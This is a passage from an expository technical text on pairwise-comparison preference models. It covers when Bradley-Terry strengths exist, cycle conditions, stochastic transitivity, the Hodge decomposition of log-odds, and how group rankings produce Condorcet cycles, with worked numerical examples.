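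If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 2/3, the rule requires p(a,c) to be exactly 0.80, so 0.79 violates it just as 0.2 does. But Georgakopoulos and Tyros show that small violations cause only small errors. Suppose one option is fixed, and the odds are multiplied around the cycle in each triple that contains it. Each product is 1 if the rule holds. If every product is between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, for some ε up to 1, the strengths built from the fixed option reproduce every probability to within a factor of 1 + ε. For example, if b is the fixed option and p(a,c) is 0.79, the product differs from 1 by about 6%, but the prediction of 0.80 for p(a,c) is only about 1% too high.

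They also describe a quick way to detect large violations. If making a table embeddable would require changing its probabilities by at least 0.1 per pair on average, then at least a tenth of its triples violate the rule. Eleven triples drawn at random will therefore include a violation with probability at least 2/3, regardless of the number of options. This method requires the exact probabilities. Frequencies in a sample almost always violate the rule somewhere by chance, so sampled data need a statistical test.

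### When some pairs are missing

Many data sets don't cover every pair. The *comparison graph* has a point for each option and a line between any two options that somebody has compared. A table with missing pairs is embeddable if some strengths reproduce all the probabilities it contains.

Checking triples may no longer be enough. Suppose people have compared a with b, b with c, c with d, and d with a, but not a with c or b with d. No triple has had all three of its pairs compared, so there are no triples on which to test the product rule. But if the odds are 2 for a over b, for b over c and for c over d, any strengths must give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for a over d, or a probability of 8/9. If the table has p(a,d) = 2/3 instead, it isn't embeddable. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* states Kolmogorov's criterion only for triples, and this table would wrongly pass that version.

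Strengths exist exactly when every cycle in the comparison graph balances, meaning that the odds multiplied around it equal 1. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024), in the working-paper version of *Cycle conditions for “Luce rationality”*, prove this by extending the proof for complete tables. They give an option r strength 1 and define the strength of any other option x as the product of the odds along any path of comparisons from x to r. If a different path gave a different strength, following one path out and the other back would make a cycle that didn't balance. So if every cycle balances, each option has only one strength, and these strengths reproduce every comparison in the table.

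Nor is it necessary to check every cycle. If a graph has n options, m compared pairs and k separate connected parts, the number of independent equations is

m − n + k.

This is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 for the ring and 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 for four options with a single pair missing. You can find suitable cycles by picking any cycle in the graph, recording it, deleting one of its lines, and repeating until no cycles remain. Only the recorded cycles need checking.

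If the graph has no cycles, any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 are embeddable. Suppose a company compares nine new products with its existing one but never with each other. Whatever the nine probabilities are, the model reproduces them if the existing product has strength 1 and each new product's strength equals its odds against the existing one. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence for or against the model. The strengths also predict the results for the 36 pairs of new products, but the data can't test those predictions. The same is true of a knockout tournament with eight players, whose seven matches form no cycle, and of reward model training data with only one pair of answers for each prompt.

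A prediction for a missing pair cannot be tested with the data, even if the graph has cycles. Makur and Singh explain that any probability for that pair is consistent with the same observations. One such prediction is the 62% chance, calculated from Bradley's strengths, that the third version of his product would be preferred to the fourth.

The graph also determines which strengths can be rescaled independently. Within a connected part, fixing one strength fixes all the others, because a path of known odds leads to each of them. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues conclude that the strengths are unique up to one positive factor for each connected part. Suppose a has met only b and c has met only d, with odds of 2 for a over b and for c over d. Then strengths of 2, 1, 2 and 1 for a, b, c and d fit, and so do 20, 10, 2 and 1. The predicted probability that a beats c is 1/2 with the first set and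 10/11 with the second.

Comparing an option from one part with an option from another would fix the scale between the two parts. This adds one pair and joins the two parts into one, so m − n + k stays the same and the comparison provides no test. Comparing a second pair across the parts would create a cycle and provide a test.

Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues took much of this method from an old problem in game theory. Several people hold different beliefs about the state of the world because they have different information. The problem is to determine whether they could all have started from the same beliefs, known as a *common prior*, and updated them correctly on what each learned. Suppose there are three possible states, a, b and c. One person learns that the state is a or b and believes a with probability 2/3. Another learns that it is b or c and believes b with probability 2/3. A third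 learns that it is a or c and believes a with probability 4/5. A common prior of 4/7 for a, 2/7 for b and 1/7 for c explains all three people's beliefs. If the third person instead believed a with probability 2/3, no common prior could explain them all, for the same reason that no strengths could fit that table.

The method also covers choices from larger sets. If a and b are both in two sets, a cycle can go from a to b using the odds from the first set and return using the odds from the second. The cycle balances when the odds are the same in both sets, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives from the previous section.

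### Probabilities of 0 and 1

A table is not embeddable if any of its preferences is certain, with probability 0 or 1. Some of these tables are still *limits* of embeddable ones, meaning that we can choose strengths that give probabilities as close to the table's as we like.

In a strict order, for example, a always beats b and c, and b always beats c. If their strengths are t², t and 1, then at t = 10 the probabilities are 0.909 for both a over b and b over c, and 0.990 for a over c. At t = 1,000, they are 0.999 for the first two and 0.999999 for a over c. As t grows, all three approach 1.

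Suppose that p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 1 but p(a,c) = 0.9. No strengths fit these probabilities, even approximately. If strengths match the 0.9, the odds of a over b and of b over c must multiply to 9, so at least one of them is 3 or less. The strengths then give a probability of at most 3/4 to a preference whose actual probability is 1. A group of people with fixed rankings could not produce these probabilities, because if everyone ranks a above b and b above c, everyone ranks a above c. A single person could produce them by paying attention to different qualities when comparing a with c.

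For tables that cover every pair, the product rule in its multiplied form tells the two cases apart:

p(a,b) × p(b,c) × p(c,a) = p(b,a) × p(c,b) × p(a,c).

Every embeddable table satisfies this equation. So does every limit of embeddable tables, because both sides change continuously with the probabilities. In the strict order, both sides are 0. If p(a,c) is 0.9 instead, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is still 0, so the equation fails.

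The converse is also true. Suppose every triple satisfies the equation and a always beats b. The right side is then 0 for any third option c, so p(b,c) × p(c,a) must be 0. Either c always beats b, or a always beats c, so no option can have an uncertain result against both a and b. The options therefore fall into tiers, where those in a higher tier always beat those in a lower one and every result within a tier is uncertain. Within each tier, the ordinary product rule holds, so the options can be given strengths. If we leave the strengths in the bottom tier as they are and multiply those in the next tier by t, those in the tier above by t², and so on, then as t grows, the results between tiers approach certainty while the odds within each tier stay the same.

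Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues obtain such tiers by reducing the noise in people's judgments to zero. They give each option a utility u, a bias α and a score of u/λ + α, where λ is the amount of noise. As λ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the option with the higher u approaches 1. Options with the same u differ in score only by their α, so their odds don't change with λ. In this model, a preference that holds with certainty reflects a real difference in value, while the strengths within a tier describe how people choose among options they value equally.

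These limits also show why the theorem excludes probabilities of 0 and 1. Georgakopoulos and Tyros state the theorem for tables that may contain these values, but their proof divides by the probabilities. A strict order, in which the higher-ranked item always wins, satisfies the multiplied equation for every triple but has no finite strengths.

A practical response is to treat every probability as positive. The economist Daniel McFadden argued in 1973 that little is lost by this, because no data can distinguish a probability of zero from an extremely small one. This is reasonable for a strict order, but the strengths then depend heavily on the small number chosen. Replacing a certain win with 0.99 gives odds of 99, and replacing it with 0.999 gives odds of 999. The table with p(a,c) = 0.9 still doesn't fit, because if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are 0.999, the product rule requires p(a,c) to be about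 0.999999. In a finite sample, one option may also win every comparison by luck, which can make the estimated strengths diverge to infinity even when no preference is certain.

### The general Luce model

Luce's model has trouble with preferences that never vary when the options also appear in other choices. Suppose a shopper always takes today's bread over yesterday's at the same price. If the formula has to hold exactly, yesterday's bread must have a strength of zero, and then the shopper would never choose it over anything with a positive strength. But the same shopper might well buy yesterday's bread sometimes when the only alternative is crackers.

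The *general Luce model* allows for this by using the strengths only where the choice is uncertain. For a set S, let the possible choices be the options that the person takes from S with a probability above zero. If a is one of them,

p_S(a) = s_a / (sum of the strengths of the possible choices in S).

The other options in S have probability 0, whatever their strengths. When two options are compared, the Bradley-Terry formula applies if both can win. Otherwise, the strengths don't affect the probabilities.

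Ahumada and Ülkü (2018), in *Luce rule with limited consideration*, and Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, arrived at this model independently. They showed that it holds if and only if balance holds for every cycle in which both options at each step have some chance of being chosen. They assumed that choices from all possible sets were available. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues removed that assumption in their working paper, as did *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, so the result also covers data that consist only of pairs. For such data, the test is to delete every comparison whose result is certain from the comparison graph and check whether the remaining cycles balance.

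With three options, deleting any one comparison leaves no cycle. A table of three options with at least one certain preference therefore always has a general Luce model, as the examples below show.

| a over b | b over c | a over c | Embeddable or a limit? | General Luce model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 | Embeddable | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Limit | Yes |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | Limit | Yes |
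| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Neither | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Neither | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | Yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Neither | No |

The table with p(a,c) = 0.9 fits the model, with strengths of 9 for a and 1 for c. Option b can have any strength, even 1,000, although a always beats b. A perfect cycle, in which a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a, also fits, with any strengths for all three options. The last table, where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 2/3, does not fit. Strengths in this model compare two options only if a path of uncertain results connects them, so ranking the options by strength can be meaningless.

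The zeros can also be interpreted in different ways. Echenique and Saito infer that one option *dominates* another if nobody ever chooses the second when the first is available. This fits yesterday's bread well but not the perfect cycle, where each option would have to dominate the next all the way round. Ahumada and Ülkü suppose instead that people choose from a *consideration set*, which may leave out some of the available options. They don't restrict how people form these sets, so their version can accommodate the cycle, but only if people ignore a different option in each pair.

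*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) summarises several other versions of the model that restrict which preferences can be certain. In the *two-stage Luce model*, the preferences that are certain form a partial order, so if a always beats b and b always beats c, then a must always beat c. This rules out both the perfect cycle and the table with p(a,c) = 0.9.

The *threshold Luce model* also links certainty to the strengths, by making the result certain when one option is sufficiently stronger than the other. It can explain the table with probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1. If a, b and c have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and people always choose the stronger option when it is more than three times as strong as the other, then they choose a over b and b over c with probability 2/3, and always choose a over c. Under the ordinary model, they would choose a over c with probability only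 4/5.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version is stricter still because it requires the options to fall into tiers. A table that covers every pair satisfies this version if and only if it is embeddable or a limit of embeddable tables.

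## Why consistent ordering is not enough

Suppose people prefer a to b with probability 0.95, b to c with probability 0.95, and a to c with probability 0.51. The ranking a, b, c agrees with the majority on every pair, so these preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model still cannot fit them exactly, because its product rule requires a probability of 0.997 for a over c. Several conditions are stronger than the existence of a consistent order but weaker than the existence of Bradley-Terry strengths.

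### From weak transitivity to Bradley-Terry

Take any three options for which p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. Three conditions, called levels of *stochastic transitivity*, put a lower limit on p(a,c):

- *weak*: p(a,c) is at least 1/2;
- *moderate*: p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c);
- *strong*: p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

A *linear model* is more demanding. It gives each option a score and states that

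p(a,b) = F(r_a − r_b),

where F is a strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and F(−x) = 1 − F(x). Bradley-Terry is the linear model in which F is the logistic function σ. Each condition implies all the weaker ones. The table below shows what they require of p(a,c) when p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.8.

| Condition | Required p(a,c) |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 0.5 |
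| Moderate transitivity | at least 0.6 |
| Strong transitivity | at least 0.8 |
| Some linear model | above 0.8 and below 1 |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 6/7, or 0.857 |

Weak transitivity holds exactly when some ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every pair. It rules out cycles and also some patterns with ties, such as a tie between a and b when b beats c and c beats a. Every embeddable table satisfies it, because the stronger option wins at least half the time. But in this example, any value of p(a,c) from 0.5 upwards avoids a cycle, and only one of those values is consistent with a set of strengths.

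### Moderate utility models

Strong transitivity fails when some pairs are easier to compare than others. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Edward Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they picked each 50% of the time. Given that even split, strong transitivity would require them to pick the larger rectangle at least 85% of the time against both.

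A *moderate utility model* allows for this by dividing the difference in value by a distance:

p(a,b) = F((u_a − u_b)/d(a,b)).

Here u is the value of an option and d measures how different two options are. A larger d makes the options harder to compare and moves the probability closer to 1/2. If F is logistic, the inmates' choices imply that d between the largest rectangle and the one with a different shape is about 2.4 times d between the largest rectangle and the one with a similar shape.

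The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from a to c is at most the sum of the distances from a to b and from b to c. The difference in value between a and c equals the sum of the differences for those two steps. The ratio of value difference to distance for a and c is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the ratios for the two steps, which produces moderate transitivity.

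He and Natenzon prove that the converse also holds for a slightly stricter version of moderate transitivity, which excludes tables where p(a,c) equals the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. The listener who prefers a corrected Beethoven recording to the uncorrected one 99 times in 100, and picks the Debussy over either with probability 3/5, narrowly fails this condition. The model would fit if the wrong note made the listener pick the Debussy over the uncorrected version with probability 0.61 instead. With a logistic F, one solution then assigns values of 10 to the Debussy, 1 to the corrected Beethoven and 0 to the uncorrected one. The two Beethovens are 0.218 apart, and the Debussy is 22.20 from the corrected version and 22.36 from the uncorrected one.

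Thurstone's model with correlated normal noise is also a moderate utility model. The distance between two options is the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms, which is small when the noise terms rise and fall together.

Moderate transitivity still restricts the probabilities considerably. Suppose p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all different and all above 1/2. Weak transitivity allows all six orderings by size. Moderate transitivity rules out the two in which p(a,c) is the smallest, and strong transitivity allows only the two in which it is the largest. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings that weak transitivity allows.

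### Strong transitivity and the 0.6 table

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, give an equivalent form of strong transitivity: if a beats b at least half the time, then a does at least as well as b against every other option. Ranking options by how often they beat a common opponent therefore gives the same order whichever opponent is used, apart from ties.

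Now suppose that someone knows that a is better than b and b is better than c, but gives the wrong answer to any question with probability 0.4. The preference table is

p(a,b) = p(b,c) = p(a,c) = 0.6.

This table is strongly transitive because p(a,c) is at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c), since all three are 0.6. But no linear model fits it. Since F is strictly increasing, p(a,b) and p(a,c) can be equal only if b and c have the same score. Then p(b,c) would be F(0) = 1/2, not 0.6.

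Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a over c would have to be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 0.692. Linear models in general require only that p(a,c) be greater than 0.6. In any linear model, a difference of two ranks must be easier to detect than a difference of one, but in the 0.6 table the chance of an error is the same however far apart the options are.

Davidson and Marschak claimed that strong transitivity guarantees a linear model for any three options, but their proof overlooks ties like these. The claim is correct for the version of strong transitivity that He and Natenzon use, which requires p(a,c) to be strictly larger than both p(a,b) and p(b,c) whenever those two are above 1/2.

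With four options, even the strict version is not enough. Each row of the following table shows how often one option beats those ranked below it.

| | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| b | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| c | | | 0.6 |

Every set of three options satisfies strict strong transitivity and fits a linear model of its own. But a over b and c over d have the same probability, so a linear model for all four options must put a as far above b as c is above d. Adding the gap between b and c to each distance shows that a must also be as far above c as b is above d. The probabilities for these two pairs differ (0.7 and 0.8), so no linear model can fit all four options. In a full table, checking three options at a time is enough for Bradley-Terry, which fixes F in advance, but not for linear models in general, because the model for each set of three could have a different F.

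### The quadruple condition

The four-option table violates the *quadruple condition*, which applies to any four options, including repeated ones:

if p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).

Every linear model satisfies this condition. The first inequality means that r_a − r_b ≥ r_c − r_d. Moving r_b and r_c across the inequality gives r_a − r_c ≥ r_b − r_d, so the second inequality holds.

Debreu proved a converse in 1958, but he also had to assume that the set of options is rich enough. As Davidson and Marschak report it, his result requires that if b beats a with a probability above q and c beats a with a probability below q, some other option beats a with probability exactly q. It also requires p(a,c) to vary continuously with p(a,b) and p(b,c). These assumptions are reasonable for drinks whose sugar content can take any value, or for bets whose prizes can vary by very small amounts,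 but they fail for a list of ten essays.

If the quadruple condition and the richness assumptions hold, there are scores for which one probability is larger than another exactly when the corresponding score difference is larger. The zero and unit of these scores are arbitrary, but everything else about them is fixed. For example, if a is twice as far above b as b is above c in one set of scores that fits, the same is true in every other set that fits. The richness assumptions ensure that there are enough intermediate options to measure one difference against another, like the marks on a ruler.

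In a finite table, the quadruple condition is necessary but not always sufficient. Davidson and Marschak describe a direct test for a known, finite set of options, in which one orders the probabilities by size, writes the corresponding inequalities between score differences, and checks whether any scores satisfy them all.

The test can also be stated without scores. Rearranging the second options in a list of comparisons doesn't change the total of the score differences, so under a linear model it cannot lower one probability without raising another. In the 0.6 table, swapping the second options of a against b and b against c gives a against c and b against itself. The first probability stays at 0.6, and the second falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If no preference in a table is certain (probability 0 or 1), a linear model exists exactly when no rearrangement of the second options, or of both the first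 and second options, lowers at least one probability without raising any.

Both tests use only the order of the probabilities. If p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.8, a linear model exists whether p(a,c) is 0.81 or 0.99, because we can choose F to fit either value. Bradley-Terry fixes F, so the exact value of every probability matters.

Preferences that hold with certainty are also a problem for linear models. Someone who always prefers six cents to five would also always prefer a fortune to nothing. Both preferences have probability 1, so if equal probabilities had to mean equal score differences, the gain of one cent would be worth as much as the fortune. Davidson and Marschak therefore assumed that no preference was certain, and tried to avoid such comparisons in their experiments.

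### The choice of noise

Once F is fixed, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C determine the probability that A beats C. Latta (1979), in *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons*, studied how this calculation depends on F. In the Bradley-Terry model, we multiply the odds for the first two comparisons to get the odds for the third. In Thurstone's model, we convert the first two probabilities to z-scores, add them, and convert the sum back to a probability.

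Suppose p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.9. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of preferring a to c are 9 × 9 = 81, so p(a,c) = 81/82, or 0.988. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve, where 0.9 corresponds to 1.2816 standard deviations, and twice that distance gives p(a,c) = 0.995. Both values are consistent with the order a, b, c, but each fits only one of the two models.

Latta shows that distributions with short tails tend to produce more extreme probabilities than those with long tails. The normal distribution has shorter tails than the logistic. With the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much longer than either, p(a,c) is only 0.949 when p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.9.

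Thurstone's normal model and the logistic Bradley-Terry model are hard to tell apart near the middle of the scale. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.6, Thurstone's model gives 0.694 for p(a,c) and Bradley-Terry gives 0.692. Even in the example with probabilities of 0.9, someone who knew p(a,b) and p(b,c) exactly would need about a thousand comparisons of a with c before the predictions differed by twice the standard error. In relative terms, the models differ more on the chance of an upset, since c beats a about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in 193 under Thurstone's model.

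### Splitting the log-odds

The conditions above determine only whether a table fits Bradley-Terry. To measure how far a table is from fitting, *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) splits it into two parts. One approach in the paper treats the log-odds of each pair as a flow along the lines of the comparison graph. One part of the flow consists of score differences. The rest circulates, with as much flowing into each option as out of it. This split is called a *combinatorial Hodge decomposition*.

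The scores are those that minimise the sum, over all compared pairs, of

(log-odds of a over b − (r_a − r_b))²,

with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If every pair has the same weight, an option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the total number of options.

In the 0.6 table, the preferred option in each pair has log-odds of ln 1.5 = 0.405. Option a is preferred to both b and c, so its score is 0.811/3 = 0.270. Option b has log-odds of 0.405 against c and −0.405 against a, so its score is 0. Option c's score is −0.270. The table below shows the split.

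| Pair | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| b over c | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| a over c | 0.405 | 0.541 | −0.135 |

The minus sign means the remainder for the last pair runs from c to a. The cyclic flow is therefore 0.135 from a to b, from b to c, and from c back to a. The log-odds around the cycle add up to three times this amount, 0.405, but the product rule requires them to add up to zero.

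The two parts are *orthogonal*, so the sum of the squared log-odds equals the sum of the squared score differences plus the sum of the squared remainders. The cyclic part makes up one ninth of this total in the 0.6 table, none of it in any embeddable table, and all of it when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with the same probability. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

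Preferences can have a cyclic flow without forming a cycle. The table with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51 satisfies weak transitivity, yet its cyclic part makes up 66% of the total. A table with a cyclic flow can also fit a linear model other than Bradley-Terry. The table with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.995 fits Thurstone's model perfectly, but its log-odds contain a small cyclic flow of about 0.29 per pair. The split measures the distance from Bradley-Terry because it uses log-odds. If it used normal quantiles instead, the same table would have no cyclic part.

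When some pairs are missing, the remainder splits into two parts. The *curl* part comes from sets of three options that break the product rule. The *harmonic* part is consistent within every set of three and circulates only around longer loops. In the ring of four options with odds of 2 for a over b, b over c, c over d and a over d, no set of three has all its pairs compared, so the remainder is entirely harmonic, with a flow of 0.347 on each line.

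Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the remainder is mostly curl, the ranking is unreliable for neighbouring options but reliable for distant ones. For example, diners might disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but almost all prefer the second group to the first. However, when every pair has been compared, the harmonic part is always zero, so its absence doesn't indicate which parts of the ranking to trust.

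### Why a likelihood fit gives different scores

People usually fit Bradley-Terry by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If a table is embeddable, this gives the same scores as least squares on the log-odds. Otherwise the two methods generally give different scores, because least squares measures errors in log-odds and the likelihood measures errors in the predicted probabilities.

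With equally many comparisons of each pair, the likelihood fit scores item a at 0.272 instead of 0.270 on the 0.6 table, a negligible difference. On the table with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.51, it scores item a at 0.681 instead of 0.995.

Fitting the model can also change the order of the options. Suppose b beats a with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.85, while a beats c with probability 0.99. A least-squares fit gives scores of 1.40 for a, 0.71 for b and −2.11 for c, so it ranks a first even though b usually beats a. With equally many comparisons of each pair, a likelihood fit ranks options by their win totals, so it ranks b first, with 1.45 against 1.39 for a.

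The near-certain win over c causes this reversal. Raising a probability from 0.85 to 0.99 adds 2.86 to the log-odds but only 0.14 to the win total, so lopsided pairs strongly influence a least-squares fit to log-odds. In a small sample, the fit may be impossible because one option can win every comparison with another, which makes the observed log-odds infinite.

### A Bayesian model with a cyclic part

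*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating both parts from the win counts. Its model sets the log-odds of each pair equal to a score difference plus a cyclic flow. Because the model includes the cyclic part, that part no longer distorts the scores as it would in an ordinary likelihood fit. The model can also include known facts about a pair, such as the sexes of two animals.

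The cyclic part has one adjustable number for each independent equation that strengths must satisfy, so a model of ten options has 36 of these numbers in addition to the nine for the scores. Fitting all of them freely would reproduce any table, including its sampling noise. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a prior distribution that pulls the cyclic numbers towards zero but lets some stay large if the data support them.

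The result is a range of plausible preference tables instead of a single estimate. The fraction of these tables that satisfy a given level of transitivity is the probability of that level. But an exact Bradley-Terry fit always has probability zero, because the prior gives no weight to a cyclic part of exactly zero. Users can only check whether the cyclic part is small enough to ignore.

In simulations with a large cyclic part, 95% intervals from a Bayesian version of ordinary Bradley-Terry contained the true log-odds only 36% of the time, compared with 92% for the new model. The new model generated these data, so the test shows how badly Bradley-Terry can fail when cycles are strong, but not how often that happens.

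Okahara and colleagues also applied the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Score differences accounted for 57% of the squared log-odds and the cyclic part for 43%. None of the plausible tables satisfied weak transitivity. Apart from differences between individual birds, a male had about an 85% chance of beating a female who was not his mate, but only a 46% chance of beating his own mate. The birds' sexes and pairings explained 82% of the score differences but only 34% of the cyclic part. Some of the remaining cyclic part may come from pooling fights over nine months, since dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season.

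For 503 conflicts among nine guanacos, the probability of weak transitivity under the model was 0.63. Even if weak transitivity were certain, it would mean only that some ranking of the nine animals agreed with the likelier winner in every pair. For Bradley-Terry strengths to exist, 28 independent equations would also have to hold.

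## When a group's rankings fit the model

When every member of a group has a fixed ranking, the group's table may still break the product rule, and the majority preferences may even form a cycle. Whether either happens depends on how the members disagree.

### From rankings to a table

Counting a group's preferences pair by pair discards much of the information about its members' rankings. Three options have six possible rankings, so describing how the group divides among them takes five numbers, but the table of pairwise preferences has only three. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings but only 45 pairs.

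The loss occurs because two people with opposite rankings, such as a, b, c and c, b, a, together add one vote to each side of every pair. Replacing them with another two people with opposite rankings, such as a, c, b and b, c, a, therefore leaves the table unchanged. The two groups of fifteen people in the first section, which have the same table, differ by exactly three such replacements. With three options, any two groups of the same size that share a table differ only by such replacements.

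Some tables cannot come from rankings. Anyone with a ranking holds one or two of these three preferences: a over b, b over c, and c over a. The sum p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) must therefore be between 1 and 2, and any three probabilities that meet this condition can come from a distribution of rankings. If each of the three is 0.7, the sum is 2.1, so no group with fixed rankings could produce that table.

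Every embeddable table comes from some distribution of rankings, because the Plackett-Luce model supplies one. In its clock picture, the chance that a's clock rings before b's doesn't depend on the other clocks, so the rankings give every pair the probability calculated from the strengths. But many groups have rankings that produce a table no strengths can reproduce.

### Four small profiles

| Profile | Rankings | a over b | b over c | a over c | Embeddable? |
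|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | one each of a-b-c, b-c-a, c-a-b | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No |
| Ordered | one each of a-b-c, a-c-b, c-b-a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | No |
| Divided | half a-b-c, half c-b-a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Unanimous | all a-b-c | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The rotated profile is the standard example of the *Condorcet paradox*. Two people in three prefer a to b, two in three prefer b to c, and two in three prefer c to a. Majority preferences that run in a circle like this form a *Condorcet cycle*. These proportions match the cyclic table from the first section, which no strengths can reproduce. The three probabilities around the cycle add up to 2, the most that fixed rankings allow, so people with fixed rankings cannot produce a stronger evenly balanced cycle of three options.

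The ordered profile has no cycle, since majorities prefer a to c, c to b, and a to b. But the odds are 2 for a over c and 2 for c over b, so the product rule requires odds of 4 for a over b, and they are only 2. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note in passing that profiles without cycles may fail to fit the model, and this profile is about the smallest example.

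Three people who rank three or more options never have an embeddable table, whether or not their preferences form a cycle. If all three agree on some pair, that pair has a probability of 0 or 1, which rules out an exact fit. Otherwise every pair splits 2 to 1, so the odds of each preference are either 2 or 1/2. In an embeddable table, the odds of a over b, b over c and c over a must multiply to 1, but three factors that are each 2 or 1/2 can only multiply to 8, 2, 1/2 or 1/8.

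The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose that of m people, k prefer a to b, l prefer b to c, and q prefer c to a. Balance requires

k × l × q = (m − k)(m − l)(m − q).

Multiplying out the right side gives a multiple of m, minus k × l × q. So 2 × k × l × q would have to be a multiple of m. If m is a prime number larger than 2, this is impossible unless the group is unanimous about one of the pairs. A group of 101 people with fixed rankings therefore never fits exactly. The smallest odd group that can fit exactly has fifteen people, like the group in the first section.

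These failures can be trivial. If 67 of 101 people prefer a to b and 67 prefer b to c, the product rule requires 80.3 people to prefer a to c, so a count of 81 doesn't fit exactly. The ordered profile's misfit is not trivial, because copying the profile a thousand times gives 3,000 people and exactly the same misfit. For a real group, it makes more sense to ask how far the table is from fitting than whether it fits exactly.

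The divided profile fits the model exactly, with equal strengths for all three options. Half the group ranks a first and half ranks it last, but the strengths are the same as for a group that tosses a coin every time. The fit also requires an even split. If 60% hold the ranking a, b, c and 40% hold the reverse, all three probabilities are 0.6, which is the table from the previous section that no linear model can fit. For any split between two opposite rankings, all three odds are equal, so the product rule requires the odds to equal their own square. This is true only when the odds are 1, which means the split is even.

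The unanimous profile gives the table of a strict order, in which the higher-ranked option in each pair is always chosen. Finite strengths can approach this table but never reproduce it, because they give both options in a pair a nonzero probability of being chosen. The model can therefore only approximate a unanimous group, although it can describe a deeply divided one exactly.

### Mixing groups that each fit

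Disagreement between factions can stop a group's preferences from fitting the model even if each faction follows it, as the following table shows. For half the people, a, b and c have strengths of 9, 1 and 1, so these people favour a and don't distinguish between the others. For the other half, the strengths are 9, 9 and 1, so they dislike c and don't distinguish between a and b.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c |
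|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second half | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whole group | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

For the whole group, the odds of a over b and of b over c are both 7/3. The product rule requires odds of 49/9 for a over c, a probability of 0.845. The actual odds are 9, a probability of 0.9.

The misfit arises because pooling people averages their probabilities, while the product rule applies to odds. Averaging the two halves' scores would give strengths of 9, 3 and 1, and the implied probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9 satisfy the rule, but nobody observes averaged scores. The logistic curve flattens as the score difference grows, so the half with a strong preference raises the pooled probability by less than its score difference would suggest.

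Pooling groups that each fit the model can even create a Condorcet cycle. Suppose three equal groups all use strengths of 9, 3 and 1, but the first gives them to a, b and c, the second to b, c and a, and the third to c, a and b. The probability that a beats b is 0.75 in the first group, 0.1 in the second and 0.75 in the third, an average of 0.533. By symmetry, b beats c and c beats a with the same average probability.

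A mixture of enough Bradley-Terry groups can come close to any table that rankings can produce, because a group with very unequal strengths almost always gives the same ranking. We therefore learn little from describing a population as such a mixture unless the number of groups is small.

### How often random rankings form cycles

Small examples prove that cycles are possible but don't show that they are common. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculated how often cycles occur when rankings are random.

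With three options, a cycle exists exactly when the shares of people who prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a are all above one half or all below it. Liu and colleagues simulated all the ways a population could divide among the six rankings, treating each division as equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of them.

Voting theorists more often assume *impartial culture*, under which each person independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways. Twelve of these are rotated profiles, so the probability of a cycle is 1/18, or 5.6%. It rises towards 8.8% as the group grows.

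More options provide more opportunities for a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that under impartial culture, with at least three people and n options, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

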